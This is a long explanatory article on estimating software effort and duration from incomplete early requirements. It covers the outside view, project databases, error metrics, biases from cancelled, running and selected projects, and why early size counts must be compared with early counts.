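# Using records of past projects to make early software estimates from incomplete requirements

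## Early software estimates and the use of past projects

Software estimation means forecasting how much labour, money and calendar time a piece of software will take. Organisations usually want the forecast early, when they have only a short list of requirements, the statements of what the software must do for its users. The list is incomplete, often badly so. One way to make an estimate from it is to find past projects that started with similarly incomplete lists and look up how long they took.

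Software costs are estimated before the requirements are complete mainly because funding decisions depend on the estimates. *Capability-Based Software Cost Estimation (CaBSCE)* (Hira, 2024) describes how US defence officials use cost estimates to decide which programmes to authorise and how to split each year's funds among the programmes already running. Every bidder must also state a cost and a schedule, which officials weigh in choosing a contractor. Yet under a 2020 Department of Defense instruction, a software programme can start building with only a capability needs statement, a high-level account of what the software should enable its users to do. The detailed requirements evolve as the team delivers working pieces and users react to them. Officials still want an estimate before building starts, and they update it every year. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006)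 explains that in Britain, the decision on whether a large transport project goes ahead is made when its promoters present a business case, which includes the estimated cost, to the Department for Transport.

Hira notes that many commercial firms avoid the need for an early estimate by building the most important features first and continuing until the customer is satisfied or has spent what it can afford. This works for a customer who can pay as the work goes along, but not for one who must choose between two proposals or put a fixed price in a tender.

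Waiting for a finished list of requirements would not solve the problem either. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on common misunderstandings about requirements, argues that the requirements of software in real use are inherently incomplete because they change along with the software. According to the paper, completeness is partial but should be sufficient. A list that is sufficient for deciding to go ahead can still be a poor guide to the amount of work.

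In an invented example, a clinic asks a supplier for a booking system and lists twelve needs, one of which is "patients can book appointments online". That line is correct, but once the developers talk to the receptionists, it might become eight requirements: show each doctor's free slots, book one, move it, cancel it, send a reminder, prevent double bookings, let reception override the calendar, and let a parent book for a child. The last needs more detail still, because someone must decide how a parent proves the relationship and at what age a child's appointments become private. If all twelve needs expanded this much, the team would build about a hundred requirements, but they will expand by different amounts, which makes the total hard to estimate from the original list.

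Malik and Boehm, in *An Empirical Study of Requirements Elaboration*, measured how high-level goals expanded into detailed requirements on 20 team projects that master's students carried out for real clients. *An Empirical Study of Requirements-to-Code Elaboration Factors* covers 25 small e-services projects and gives the ratio between the number of items at each level of detail and the next, down to lines of code. An estimator who knew such a ratio in advance could scale up a short list of early requirements, but student teams and small e-services projects are a narrow basis for working it out.

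### Effort, duration and size

Effort is the labour a project takes, measured in person-hours or person-months. Duration, often called the schedule, is the calendar time it takes, measured in months. Five developers working for six months put in 30 person-months of effort. Ten developers would probably not finish the same job in three months, because newcomers take time to learn the system and a larger team spends more of its day coordinating. So estimators also need to make an assumption about staffing to turn an effort estimate into a duration.

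Size is the amount of software to build. It is not a stand-in for effort, so someone who knows the size still needs a rule for converting it to effort. The 2020 cost guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) compares the Boeing 757 with the Boeing 777, which first flew about ten years later. The code grew 21-fold and the cost of developing it more than 28-fold, so each line cost at least a third more. The gap was wider between the F-16 and F-35 fighters, where the code grew 177-fold and the cost almost 300-fold.

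Lines of code are the usual unit of size in US government estimates, but Hira points out that nobody can estimate them accurately until a programme is nearly complete. On the day of the estimate, an estimator can instead count the twelve lines on the clinic's list, which gives the early size. The same kind of count at the end, about a hundred, is the final size. Confusing the two would put the clinic's estimate out by a factor of about eight.

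### The inside view and the outside view

Given the clinic's list, most teams would break the work into tasks (design the calendar, build the login, connect the reminder service), estimate each one and add up the estimates. The alternative is to skip this breakdown and look up what similar past systems took.

The argument for that alternative goes back to a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the report version, *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. In planning, this leads to what they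 named the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of projects running late. They cited engineers' estimates of repair times at power stations, and added that the error frequently occurs even where underestimating carries a penalty.

Estimates made by adding up tasks tend to be too low, partly because people underestimate the combined chance of unlikely troubles. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent troubles at 5% apiece, the chance of at least one is 40%. When the requirements are incomplete, a further and probably larger reason is that the team can add up only the tasks it knows about. If nobody has listed the requirement that a parent can book for a child, for example, the plan leaves out that work. Adding a margin for slippage helps less than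 people expect because, as Kahneman and Tversky observed, the adjusted figure tends to stay too close to the starting one. The durations of past projects already include the work that nobody foresaw, because those teams had to do it.

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished an internal approach, in which the estimator works task by task, from an external approach, based on the question "how long do such projects usually last?" The internal approach is now known as the inside view, the term used in Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and the external approach as the outside view.

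Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher who helped turn the idea into a procedure for British transport projects, calls the method reference class forecasting and gives it three steps:

1. Choose a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a real comparison.
2. Set out the distribution of their results.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Suppose the clinic's supplier has built nine booking systems from requirements lists of similar length, and they took 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 16, 19 and 27 months. The developers have added up the time for each task and estimated six months, which is shorter than any of the past projects took. If nothing sets the clinic's project apart from those nine, the natural estimate is the median, 12 months, though three of the nine took 16 months or more.

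Placing the new project is the loosest of these instructions, and Kahneman and Tversky were more exact about it. Their own procedure has five steps. After choosing the class and assessing its distribution, the expert makes an intuitive estimate, judges how predictable such outcomes are, and pulls the estimate towards the class average to match:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

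Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Where no record of past predictions exists, they suggested asking how often the expert could tell which of two cases would have the higher outcome. If that share is p, then 2p − 1 is a rough estimate of ρ. For a developer who would order 80% of pairs correctly, ρ is about 0.6. The nine projects average 13.6 months, so the six-month estimate becomes 13.6 − 0.6 × (13.6 − 6), or about 9 months. If the developer would order only 60% correctly, it becomes about 12 months. The result depends heavily on the guess at p, and they warned that hindsight leads people to think outcomes are more predictable than they are.

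When the two psychologists proposed their procedures, they acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated them and offered them as suggestions for better practice. Flyvbjerg makes a stronger claim, that experiments have shown the method to be more accurate than conventional forecasting. In the experiment he describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their expected ratings were 20% lower. Asking people about past results can therefore temper their optimism, but the experiment doesn't show that a list of old software projects predicts a new one.

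### When past results carry over

Flyvbjerg retells a more relevant story of Kahneman's, though it is a single case. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from a comparable stage. The expert answered that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert saw nothing that made the present team any better, and it finished after eight years. A database of finished projects would omit the teams that gave up.

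The words "at a comparable stage" are the most important part of that question. Past results apply to a new project when it is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it would not stand out if it were shuffled in among them. If the clinic's project is exchangeable with the nine old ones, each of the ten has the same chance of being the slowest. The clinic's system therefore has a one-in-ten chance of taking longer than 27 months, and this estimate requires no theory of why projects run late.

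When a new project is shuffled in with past ones to see whether it stands out, the comparison has to use what people knew when they made each estimate. The clinic's twelve lines of requirements would stand out at once beside nine ninety-line specifications, even if all ten projects were booking systems for clinics. The other teams had already spent months finding out what their users wanted, and their recorded durations may begin only after that.

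Something similar happened in Edinburgh in 2004, when the consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the cost of a planned tram line. The line's promoters had put the cost at £255 million before any allowance for risk. Using British guidance drawn from past rail projects, Arup calculated that the line would need a budget of £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it. Arup added that even this was probably low, because the guidance applied to budgets at the decision to build, when more is known about a project, and the tram line had not yet reached an outline business case.

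A related mistake is to include facts from the end of a project in the comparison. In *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, Ihsine and Ihsine (2026) tested estimating methods on four public collections of finished projects, using only facts that someone could plausibly have known when estimating. They removed the recorded duration from two of the collections. It would have predicted effort very well, but it is known only after a project ends.

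Exchangeability can fail in other ways, for instance when the new team works differently from the old ones. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software that AI agents write, is motivated by this difference, since older models use human traits such as programmers' experience as inputs. Having a data set doesn't guarantee exchangeability either. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, point out that collections of software projects are clearly not random samples, and that researchers tend not to state which population they have in mind. Somebody has to judge whether the clinic belongs with the nine and defend that judgement.

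### Scoring an estimate

Testing an estimation method means comparing its estimates with what the projects finally took. One measure is log error, ln(estimate ÷ actual). It is zero for a perfect estimate and positive when the estimate was too high. An estimate of twice the actual result has a log error of +0.69, and an estimate of half the actual result has one of −0.69. Ihsine and Ihsine calculate that an error of 0.1 in either direction means the estimate was off by a factor of about 1.105.

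MMRE, the mean magnitude of relative error, is older and far more common. For each project it takes the gap between actual and estimate, ignores the sign and divides by the actual; the score is the average over all projects. Shepperd and MacDonell show what is wrong with it using two projects, here with the log errors added and hours as the unit:

| Actual effort | Estimate | Relative error | Log error |
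|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100 hours | 900% | +2.30 |
| 100 hours | 10 hours | 90% | −2.30 |

Both estimates miss by 90 hours and by a factor of ten. The relative error is ten times as large for the overestimate.

Percentage error is the size of the miss divided by the actual value. Since an estimate cannot go below zero, an underestimate can be off by at most 100%, while an overestimate can be off by any percentage. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) notes the absurd result that always forecasting zero gives an average error of 100%, which beats any method with a higher average error.

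The same bias appears in less extreme cases. Suppose a job is equally likely to take 50 hours or 200. Someone who always estimates 50 has relative errors of 0% and 75%, an average of 37.5%. Someone who always estimates 200 has relative errors of 300% and 0%, an average of 150%. The average absolute log error is 0.69 for both.

Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, worked out which estimate gets the best MMRE when effort is roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve and a few projects take far more effort than the rest. They found that the mode, the single most likely effort, gets the best score, rather than the median or the mean. If the logarithm of effort has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median is exp(μ) and the mode is exp(μ − σ²), which is lower. With a median of 100 person-days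 and σ of 0.7, the mode is about 61 person-days, and roughly three in four projects take more than that. The researchers accept MMRE for scoring estimates of the most likely effort, but it is the wrong score for a budget that should be enough half the time.

Real data also show, less starkly, that MMRE tends to favour models that underestimate. In *What accuracy statistics really measure*, Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) fitted three regressions of effort on size to 81 projects. The model fitted to logarithms had the best MMRE, 0.60 against 0.65 and 0.70, but it was also the most prone to underestimate and had the fewest estimates within 25% of the actual effort. Its median ratio of estimate to actual was 0.90, compared with exactly 1 for another model. However, the geometric mean of its ratios was 1, so it had no bias on the logarithmic scale.

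Ihsine and Ihsine report log errors and choose not to rely on MMRE. Other papers still use it, including *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) and *Enhancing Analogy-Based Software Effort Estimation with Firefly Algorithm Optimization* (2025). A method that scores best on MMRE may do so partly because it estimates low, and software estimates already tend to be too low.

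## What project records contain and which projects they leave out

Checking how accurate an estimate was requires both the estimate and the actual result, but most collections of software project records contain only the result. Most also leave out how long the requirements list was at the start, so the clinic's supplier could not tell whether a booking system that took 13 months began with a list as short as the clinic's.

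A record that can support an early estimate needs the date of the estimate, the stage the project had reached, the early size, and the estimated effort and duration, all written down at the start. The actual effort, actual duration and final size must be added at the end. The record also needs the type of software, so that estimators don't compare a booking system with a flight controller, and a note of which activities the hours cover.

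The activities that a project's recorded hours cover can change the total a great deal. One team may log its hours from the first meeting with the receptionists to the last training session, while another logs only programming and testing. *Effort Estimation* (2012) lists the fields in a large collection run by the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), and two of them deal with this problem. One shows which of six activities, from planning to implementation, the hours include. The other shows whose hours are counted, on a scale from 1 (the development team alone) to 4 (also support staff, computer operators and the client's own people). A further field gives the number of months in which nothing happened, for instance because the client had not yet signed something off. An estimator who has to promise a delivery date should include those months in the project's duration,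 since the next client will probably be slow to sign as well.

### A paired record from the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department has collected records of both estimates and results since the early 2000s. *New Effort and Schedule Estimation Models for Agile Processes* (Madachy, Rosa and Clark, 2022) describes the department's Software Resources Data Report. The developer files an initial report shortly after winning the contract and a final report after completing it. Both give the number of functional requirements (what the software must do) and external interface requirements (how it must connect to other systems) that the parties agreed at the outset. The final report also gives the number of requirements added, modified and deleted during the project.

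Here are the two reports for an invented training system:

| | Initial report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements agreed at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Functional requirements added / modified / deleted | | 60 / 50 / 20 |
| Interface requirements agreed at the start | 40 | 40 |
| Interface requirements added / modified / deleted | | 15 / 6 / 5 |
| Peak staff | 22 | 27 |
| Effort | 60,000 hours (estimated) | 84,000 hours (actual) |
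| Duration | 24 months (estimated) | 31 months (actual) |

The early size is 240 requirements. The project added 75 and deleted 25, so the final size is 290 and requirements growth is 21%. The overrun ratio is 1.4 for effort and about 1.3 for duration. The 56 modified requirements do not change the count, but many of them required rework, so two projects with the same growth can differ a good deal in wasted effort.

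Madachy and colleagues fitted models to 36 projects. They chose the 240-type count as the input because the department has no other measure of size when it sets budgets and judges bids. Agile teams, which build software in short cycles, usually measure size in user stories or story points, but in defence contracts the developers supply those only after the award.

The initial report combines information from before and after the contract award. The government writes the high-level requirements before the award, so the size figure based on them is an early one. The effort, duration and staffing figures come from the winning developer after the competition, in which low figures may have helped it win.

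Even with a form for both the initial and final reports, the data may not be usable. Woods (2016), who chaired a Defense Department working group on the reports, estimated that about 40% of the data was good enough for ordinary cost analysis. Only about 20% was good enough for studying growth, which requires matching initial and final reports. Contractors had sent the reports in varying formats, some as PDF files, and a Navy team typed them into a spreadsheet. Sorting out an anomaly took six to eight months, and sometimes nobody could correct it. The form had more than 170 fields, including ratings of staff experience that the group wanted to drop as too subjective.

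The department approved a new form in June 2016. According to CADE's *Software Data*, a page from the department's cost-data office, it replaced the separate initial and final forms for new contracts above $20 million in development or $1 million a year in maintenance. Developers still report estimates at the start and actual figures at the end. Doswell said in a 2018 briefing that a joint team from the armed services checks every submission before the department accepts it.

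*Software Resource Data Reports (SRDR)* (2025), a Department of Defense statement justifying the paperwork, projected only 144 development reports a year from 12 respondents, at 16 hours of work per report. Government cost analysts can download the reports, but the department does not publish the results. The clinic's supplier has no access to them, and records of contracts this large would be of little use to it anyway. It could more easily copy the procedure, by recording the early count when the contract is signed and keeping that record.

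### What the other collections hold

National software measurement associations founded ISBSG, a not-for-profit body, in 1997. Researchers use its collection of project records more than any other. *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Database* (Minkiewicz, 2013) reported close to 6,000 projects, and ISBSG (2026) now reports over 13,000, covering both development and enhancement. Organisations in more than 26 countries submit their completed projects and receive a free report comparing them with similar ones. Anyone else can subscribe to the data. Contributors must measure size in function points, a count of what the software does for its users, based on features such as its inputs, outputs, enquiries and files.

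The minimum submission has 13 fields. They include total hours, elapsed months, the activities covered and whose time the hours count, which is most of what a record needs at the end of a project. No field holds information from the beginning of the project. The size is the number of function points delivered, and the year is the year of completion.

The 2012 ISBSG field list has optional entries for the size, effort, cost and delivery date that the team estimated during planning. It also has one for the date of the estimate, although that comes from an older version of the questionnaire. So an ISBSG record can be a paired record if the contributor filled in the estimates.

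Researchers seldom use the planning-stage estimates. *The usage of ISBSG data fields in software effort estimation* (González-Ladrón-de-Guevara, Fernández-Diego and Lokan, 2016) reviews 107 papers that used the collection to estimate effort. Functional size was the most common input, used in 62% of the papers, and none of the 20 most common inputs was a planning-stage estimate. These models mostly predict effort from a size that nobody knew when the project began. ISBSG's Early Estimate Checker takes functional size, development type, language type and platform. If the clinic's supplier entered an early count, the tool would presumably match it with past projects that were that size at delivery but had started out smaller.

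QSM, which sells the estimating software SLIM, has gathered records of over 14,400 completed projects since 1978 from its customers and its own consultants. Customers see this data as trend lines in QSM's tools. QSM's *Reconstructing Completed Software Projects* explains how to add a project. The basic fields are size, duration, effort and defects. If nobody kept timesheets, an interviewer asks the project manager when the work started, how many people were on it and when that number changed. For example, two people for three months, then three people for seven months, then four people for three months make 39 person-months over 13 months. The interview takes 10 to 20 minutes.

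This method recovers effort and duration with little work, but it relies on the manager's memory. It measures size by counting the new and modified code afterwards, and has no step for recovering the original requirements list. The supplier could add one by looking for the old tender or proposal, which often survives.

The same document reports that about 83% of projects in the QSM collection have data for both design and building, 40% for the earlier work of defining the concept, and 36% for support after delivery. Most of the records therefore leave out the effort of turning a vague need into a project. In a sample of projects completed from 2010 on, QSM found that about 80% were business systems, many of them from financial services, so the collection is more useful for estimating a clinic's booking system than radar software.

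Four older files are free to download, and a great deal of academic work on estimating rests on them. Ihsine and Ihsine, whose tests used all four, give the number of complete records in each:

| File | Complete records | Other facts in the record | Estimate made at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desharnais | 77 | Function points, experience of team and manager, language, year of completion (1983 to 1988) | None |
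| China | 499 | Function points by component, development type, duration | None |
| Maxwell | 63 | Size, application and environment, 15 technical factors, duration | None |
| Kitchenham | 145 | Function points, duration | Effort and duration |

The Kitchenham file, from *An empirical study of maintenance and development estimation accuracy* (Kitchenham, Lawrence Pfleeger and colleagues, 2002), is the exception because all 145 projects came from one outsourcing company that made estimates as part of its standard process and kept them. These estimates make it possible to calculate overrun ratios, but not requirements growth, which requires a size from the start of the project and another from the end. Ihsine and Ihsine treated function points as known in advance, which is generous if the counts date from the end of the project.

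### Records inside one organisation

Organisations would naturally look for similar projects among their own, but few have many on file. Trendowicz, Münch and Jeffery (2008), in *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation*, surveyed ten software organisations between 2005 and 2008. These organisations usually had no more than ten past projects on which to base an estimate. They estimated that 20% to 30% of their data was missing, and on average 10% to 20% of the projects on file were exceptional cases, unlikely to recur.

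One organisation had measured about 600 projects, but the data were so inconsistent and incomplete that they were practically useless for estimating, even after a great effort to clean them. Trendowicz and colleagues blame a failure to decide what the data were for before collecting them. Formal process certificates did not help much. Some organisations with high ratings had trouble collecting even a minimum of useful data, while others with a more basic certificate had dozens of projects on file.

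The survey covered only ten organisations and is now about two decades old. A later study suggests that the difficulty lies partly in effort data. *Effort and Cost in Software Engineering* (Huijgens, van Deursen and colleagues, 2017) covers 488 projects from three banking and telecom companies in the Netherlands and Belgium. Specialist teams had measured all of them between 2008 and 2016, and each company had far more than ten projects. The companies had recorded size, cost and duration, but had effort data for only 22 of the 488 projects. The clinic's supplier could estimate duration from records like these, but would have almost no effort data to work from.

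### Missing fields

The large collections have gaps too. González-Ladrón-de-Guevara and colleagues looked at the 4,744 projects in one ISBSG release that had either of the two best quality ratings. Every record included the development type, but 19% lacked the platform, 28% the type of application, 42% whether the team followed a development methodology, and 85% the number of user locations. ISBSG's reviewers rate each submission from A to D, largely on how complete it is, as Fernández-Diego and González-Ladrón-de-Guevara (2014) also note in *Potential and Limitations of the ISBSG Dataset in Enhancing Software Engineering Research*. A complete record can still be inaccurate, for example if a manager with a poor memory filled it in.

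The simplest remedy is to delete any project with a gap, and 35% of the 107 papers did so. The share of projects lost rises quickly with the number of fields an analysis needs. If it needs six fields, and each is missing from a quarter of the records independently of the others, only 18% of the records are complete, so an organisation with ten past projects would be left with about two. In practice, gaps cluster in the same neglected records, so the loss is usually smaller. But a team that has stopped filling in its timesheets may well be in trouble, and deleting its record would then make past projects look smoother than they were.

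Some researchers drop the field instead of the project, for example any field that is blank in more than 40% of records. Others fill in the missing values, usually by finding the few projects most like the incomplete one on the fields that both have, and copying or averaging their values. 14% of the papers used this method. It keeps the project in the analysis, but it fills in a typical value where the real one may have been unusual, so an analyst who treats the filled records as real will see less variation than there was.

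Since 2003, ISBSG has published an adjusted effort figure that adds an estimate for any activities the contributor left out. If a supplier reported only the hours for building and testing, the adjusted figure includes estimated hours for the rest of the project. Of the 107 papers, 20 do not make clear which kind of effort they predict, and none compares the figures to see whether the choice affects accuracy.

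None of these remedies works when the early size is missing. Filling it in from the final size requires assuming a rate of requirements growth, which is what the estimator wanted to learn.

### Cancelled projects and projects still running

Unlike gaps in a record, projects missing from a collection can't be seen in its data. ISBSG, QSM and the four public files include only completed projects, so cancelled ones are absent. Trendowicz and colleagues cite a figure of 19% for software projects that organisations never complete. At that rate, the supplier would have started about eleven booking systems to have the nine in its files.

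The clinic's 90% chance of having its system within 27 months applies only if the project finishes. With a 19% chance of cancellation, the chance falls to about 73%, which is the number the clinic would probably want to hear.

According to Woods, the quality flags in the Defense Department's database include one for terminated programmes, so an analyst can find those programmes. An organisation can do the same in its own files by recording when it stopped a project, how much effort it had spent and how long the requirements list was at the start.

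Projects still under way are missing for a different reason, and their absence distorts the newest records most. Suppose that a firm starts three projects every January, and that they always take 8, 14 and 26 months. At the end of 2025 an analyst collects all the finished ones:

| Started | Finished by the end of 2025 | Still running | Average of the finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 8, 14 and 26 months | none | 16 months |
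| January 2024 | 8 and 14 months | one, after 24 months | 11 months |
| January 2025 | 8 months | two, after 12 months | 8 months |

The firm seems to have doubled its speed in two years, although nothing has changed. Together, the six finished projects average 13 months, three months below the true average.

Dropping the recent years would remove the distortion but also the most relevant records. Survival analysis makes it possible to keep them. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and Sentas, Angelis and Stamelos applied it to the durations of software projects. If a project is still running after 12 months, the analysis uses the fact that it will take more than 12 months.

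The calculation goes through each month in which projects finished and counts only the projects that the analyst had followed for that long. All nine of the firm's projects had reached month 8, and three finished then, leaving two thirds unfinished. At month 14 the analyst can count only four, because three had finished and two were still running at 12 months old. Two of the four finished, which halves the unfinished share to one third. At month 26 only one project was left, and it finished. The calculation correctly gives 8 months for a third of projects, 14 for a third and 26 for a third.

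Real data are less tidy, and the long end of the distribution is especially uncertain because it rests on the few projects old enough to have run that long. The method also assumes that running projects will finish at the same rate as older ones did. That is reasonable for projects that were simply still under way when the analyst collected the data. An analyst could also treat cancelled projects as unfinished on the day they stopped, but the assumption is doubtful for them because managers tend to cancel projects that are going badly, so it is safer to count cancellations separately.

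To do any of this, the analyst needs a list of projects that have started, and collections of finished projects do not include one. The Defense Department's initial reports come close to being such a list. An initial report with no final report may belong to a project that is still running, but someone has to check that the contract is still active and that the final report has not been lost.

### Firms that do not volunteer and proposals that nobody approved

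Contributors to ISBSG choose which of their projects to submit. A firm that can count function points and is willing to share its results is probably better organised than most, and it may prefer to submit projects that went well. González-Ladrón-de-Guevara and colleagues warn of this bias but do not measure it.

Huijgens and colleagues give a rough indication of how volunteered records can differ from complete ones. They compared the whole portfolios of the three Dutch and Belgian companies, good projects and bad, with 172 ISBSG projects that had a recorded cost. Project sizes were similar, with medians of 116 and 125 function points, but the median cost per function point was €2,684 in the company portfolios and €602 in the ISBSG set. Volunteering cannot explain all of this gap, because the two groups also differ in country, industry and perhaps in what they count as a cost. Even so, an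 estimator who had only the ISBSG figure would have estimated far too low for those three companies.

The Defense Department avoids the bias of voluntary reporting by requiring reports above its thresholds, but no collection can include results from projects that nobody approved. Jørgensen argues that approval favours underestimated projects because a low estimate makes a proposal look like good value. The approved projects therefore include more than their share of low estimates, even if estimators as a group are right on average.

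Suppose five suppliers each propose a system that would take 12 months, and they estimate 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months. The average estimate is 12, so as a group they have no bias. If clients approve only proposals of 12 months or less, three go ahead, with overrun ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0. Anyone who studies the finished projects will find an average overrun of 23% and conclude that software people underestimate. If the five were competing for a single contract and the shortest schedule won, the only project on record would have overrun by 50%.

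Whether to correct for such an overrun depends on who is using the estimate. A client about to accept the lowest of several bids should expect a similar overrun, because the past clients chose their bids the same way. A supplier's estimator making a first estimate, before any client has chosen a bid, has no such reason to expect one. Adding 23% to an unbiased estimate of 12 months would wrongly raise it to almost 15. The recorded durations are safer to use than the ratios, since all three approved projects took 12 months and the two that clients turned down would have too.

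An organisation cannot tell from recorded overruns how much comes from selection and how much from the optimism that Kahneman and Tversky described, because both raise the ratio of actual to estimated figures. It can begin to separate them by keeping the estimates from proposals it lost. If those were no higher than its estimates for similar work that it won, approval probably did not favour low estimates, and the overruns probably come from the organisation's own optimism.

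## Why early requirements must be compared with early requirements

Suppose the clinic's supplier has kept better records than most and knows how many lines were on the first list and how many requirements were in the finished product for each of its old booking systems. It should base its rule for estimating effort on the first-list counts, because the clinic has given it only a first list. The finished counts describe what the team really built, but a rule based on them would give too low an estimate because the clinic's list is going to grow.

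### The error from mixing early and final sizes

Estimators often use a rule that is a straight line between logarithms:

ln(effort) = a + b × ln(final size) + noise

Here a sets the general level of effort and b describes how effort rises with size. If b is 1, doubling the size doubles the effort, and if b is above 1, larger systems take more effort per requirement. The noise is everything else that affects effort, such as a difficult client. The estimator finds a and b by fitting the line to past projects.

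Suppose b is 1.05 and requirements always grow by 25%, so a project that starts with 80 requirements ends with 100. The rule should be given the final 100, but only 80 are known on the day of the estimate. The estimate is therefore 21% too low, because 0.8^1.05 is 0.79. Adding more past projects doesn't help, because it only gives more precise values of a and b for final sizes.

The supplier could fit the rule on early sizes instead. Since the final size is 1.25 times the early size, the line becomes:

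ln(effort) = [a + b × ln(1.25)] + b × ln(early size) + noise

The part in square brackets is a single constant, which can be fitted without knowing the growth rate. The recorded effort includes the work on requirements that arrived late, so the constant already includes average growth. An estimator who then adds 25% for growth counts it twice.

A rule fitted on early lists goes wrong in the other direction when the new client has a mature specification. If that client has spent six months settling 100 requirements that will hardly change, the constant still allows for 25% growth that isn't coming, and the estimate is 26% too high. With an invented 20 hours for a system of one requirement, the four combinations look like this:

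| Past sizes used to fit the rule | Size entered for the new project | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 100, the final count | 2,518 hours | None |
| Final | 80, the early count | 1,992 hours | 21% too low |
| Early | 80, the early count | 2,518 hours | None |
| Early | 100, from a mature specification | 3,183 hours | 26% too high |

The clinic's list is far less complete than this, so for its project the error would be much larger.

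Most well-known cost models use final sizes. *Early Phase Cost Models for Agile Software Processes in the US DoD* (Rosa, Madachy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts its approach with COCOMO II, a widely used model whose constants come from the final size, final cost factors and final effort of past projects. The paper's own models also use final effort, but they take the size and cost factors that developers reported at the start.

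### How a noisy early count flattens the slope

Requirements lists grow by different amounts, not always by 25%, because some clients write down nearly everything at the start and others leave most of it out. The shortest early lists in the supplier's files therefore include some from larger systems whose clients wrote little, and the longest include some from average-sized systems whose clients were thorough. As a result, effort rises less steeply with the early count than with the final count.

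Some more invented numbers show how much. Suppose that ln(final size) has a variance of 1.0 across the past projects, and that the early count differs from the final one by noise with a variance of 0.25 on the same scale, unrelated to how big the system really is. Let b be 1, and let actual effort scatter around the final-size line with a standard deviation of 0.4. When the estimator fits the line on early counts, the slope is:

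b × 1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 0.25) = 0.8

Doubling the early count now goes with 1.74 times the effort instead of twice the effort.

The scatter also grows. Given the early count, ln(final size) still has a variance of 1.0 − (1.0² ÷ 1.25) = 0.2. Adding this to the original variance of 0.4² = 0.16 gives 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. A 95% range, about two standard deviations each way, widens from a factor of 2.2 either side of the estimate to a factor of 3.3. For an estimate of 1,000 hours, the range widens from 450 to 2,200 hours to 300 to 3,300 hours.

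The slope of 0.8 is the right one for estimating a new project, because the new project's early count is also noisy and this slope best predicts effort from such a count. Correcting the slope back to 1 would suit a researcher studying the true effect of size. The wider range is also right for the estimate, because the narrower range applies only when the final size is known.

The slope flattens more when the noise is large relative to the spread of sizes. If the supplier's systems were all similar in size, with a variance of 0.25 in ln(final size), the same noise would cut the slope to 0.5. If growth were unrelated to the length of the early list, the slope would stay at 1 and only the range would widen. So it matters whether short lists grow more than long ones.

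### How much requirement lists grow

Malik and Boehm counted the goals that each of their 20 student teams had at the end of the project's first phase, and the requirements in the software each team delivered. For each team they calculated an elaboration factor, the number of requirements that came out of the original goals divided by the number of goals the team kept. The factors ranged from 0.75 to 4.33. Two were below 1. One of those teams had merged pairs of goals into single requirements, and the other understood its system so well that it had written its goals in as much detail as requirements.

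The researchers sorted the other 18 projects into groups with low, medium and high factors, and fitted lines with slopes of 1.15, 1.87 and 3.14 requirements per goal. The low and medium lines inevitably fit very closely, because the researchers had formed the groups from the factors themselves. To use these lines, an estimator would have to know a project's group before it began. The best clue was the type of project, since all six in the high group were web-based databases. The clinic's booking system could also be described as one, but three other web-based databases had factors of 1, 1.1 and 2.

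The elaboration factor also leaves out goals that the team dropped and requirements that had no connection with any original goal. Nobody can identify either at the start, so the full counts are more useful to an estimator. The 20 teams began with 127 goals, dropped 34 and delivered 223 requirements, 62 of which were unconnected with the original goals. The ratio of delivered requirements to original goals ranged from 0.6 to 5.5, with a median of 2.1.

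In these projects the short lists did grow more. The six teams with four goals or fewer went from 19 goals to 56 requirements in total, while the six with eight or more went from 62 to 64. Part of this difference probably comes from how the course selected projects. *Quantifying requirements elaboration to improve early software cost estimation* (Malik and Boehm, 2011) reports that the organisers screened out projects too complex or too long for a student team to finish in two semesters. Teams with similar capacity would deliver similar amounts, however many goals they started with.

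Defence contracts start from much fuller lists. In the 36 agile projects that Madachy and colleagues studied, requirements changed by 19% on average, and by at least 12% in more than half of the projects. This measure is the number of requirements added, modified and deleted, divided by the starting number, so it differs from growth. By the same measure, the invented training system in the previous section changed by 65%, although its count grew by only 21%.

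Net growth in the requirements count is usually close to zero. The Software Engineering Institute (2017), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the initial and final reports of 167 defence projects and found a median change of 0%. After excluding the most extreme cases at each end, it found that the count fell in 59 projects, rose in 55 and stayed the same in 36. The developers of some of those 36 projects may have copied the old number into the new report.

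*Software Size Growth Study* (Russo and Wallshein, 2017) analysed 129 pairs from the same reporting system, so its data probably overlap with the institute's. The median change was again 0%, but the mean was +36%, and individual projects ranged from −83% to +971%. Yet the average list grew only from 274 requirements to 276. A few short lists that grew several times over can raise the mean percentage while adding few requirements to the total.

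The institute also fitted a line to the trimmed data, which gives final count = 1.28 × (early count)^0.95:

| Early count | Expected final count | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 5 to 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 46 to 218 |
| 1,000 | 882 | 405 to 1,921 |

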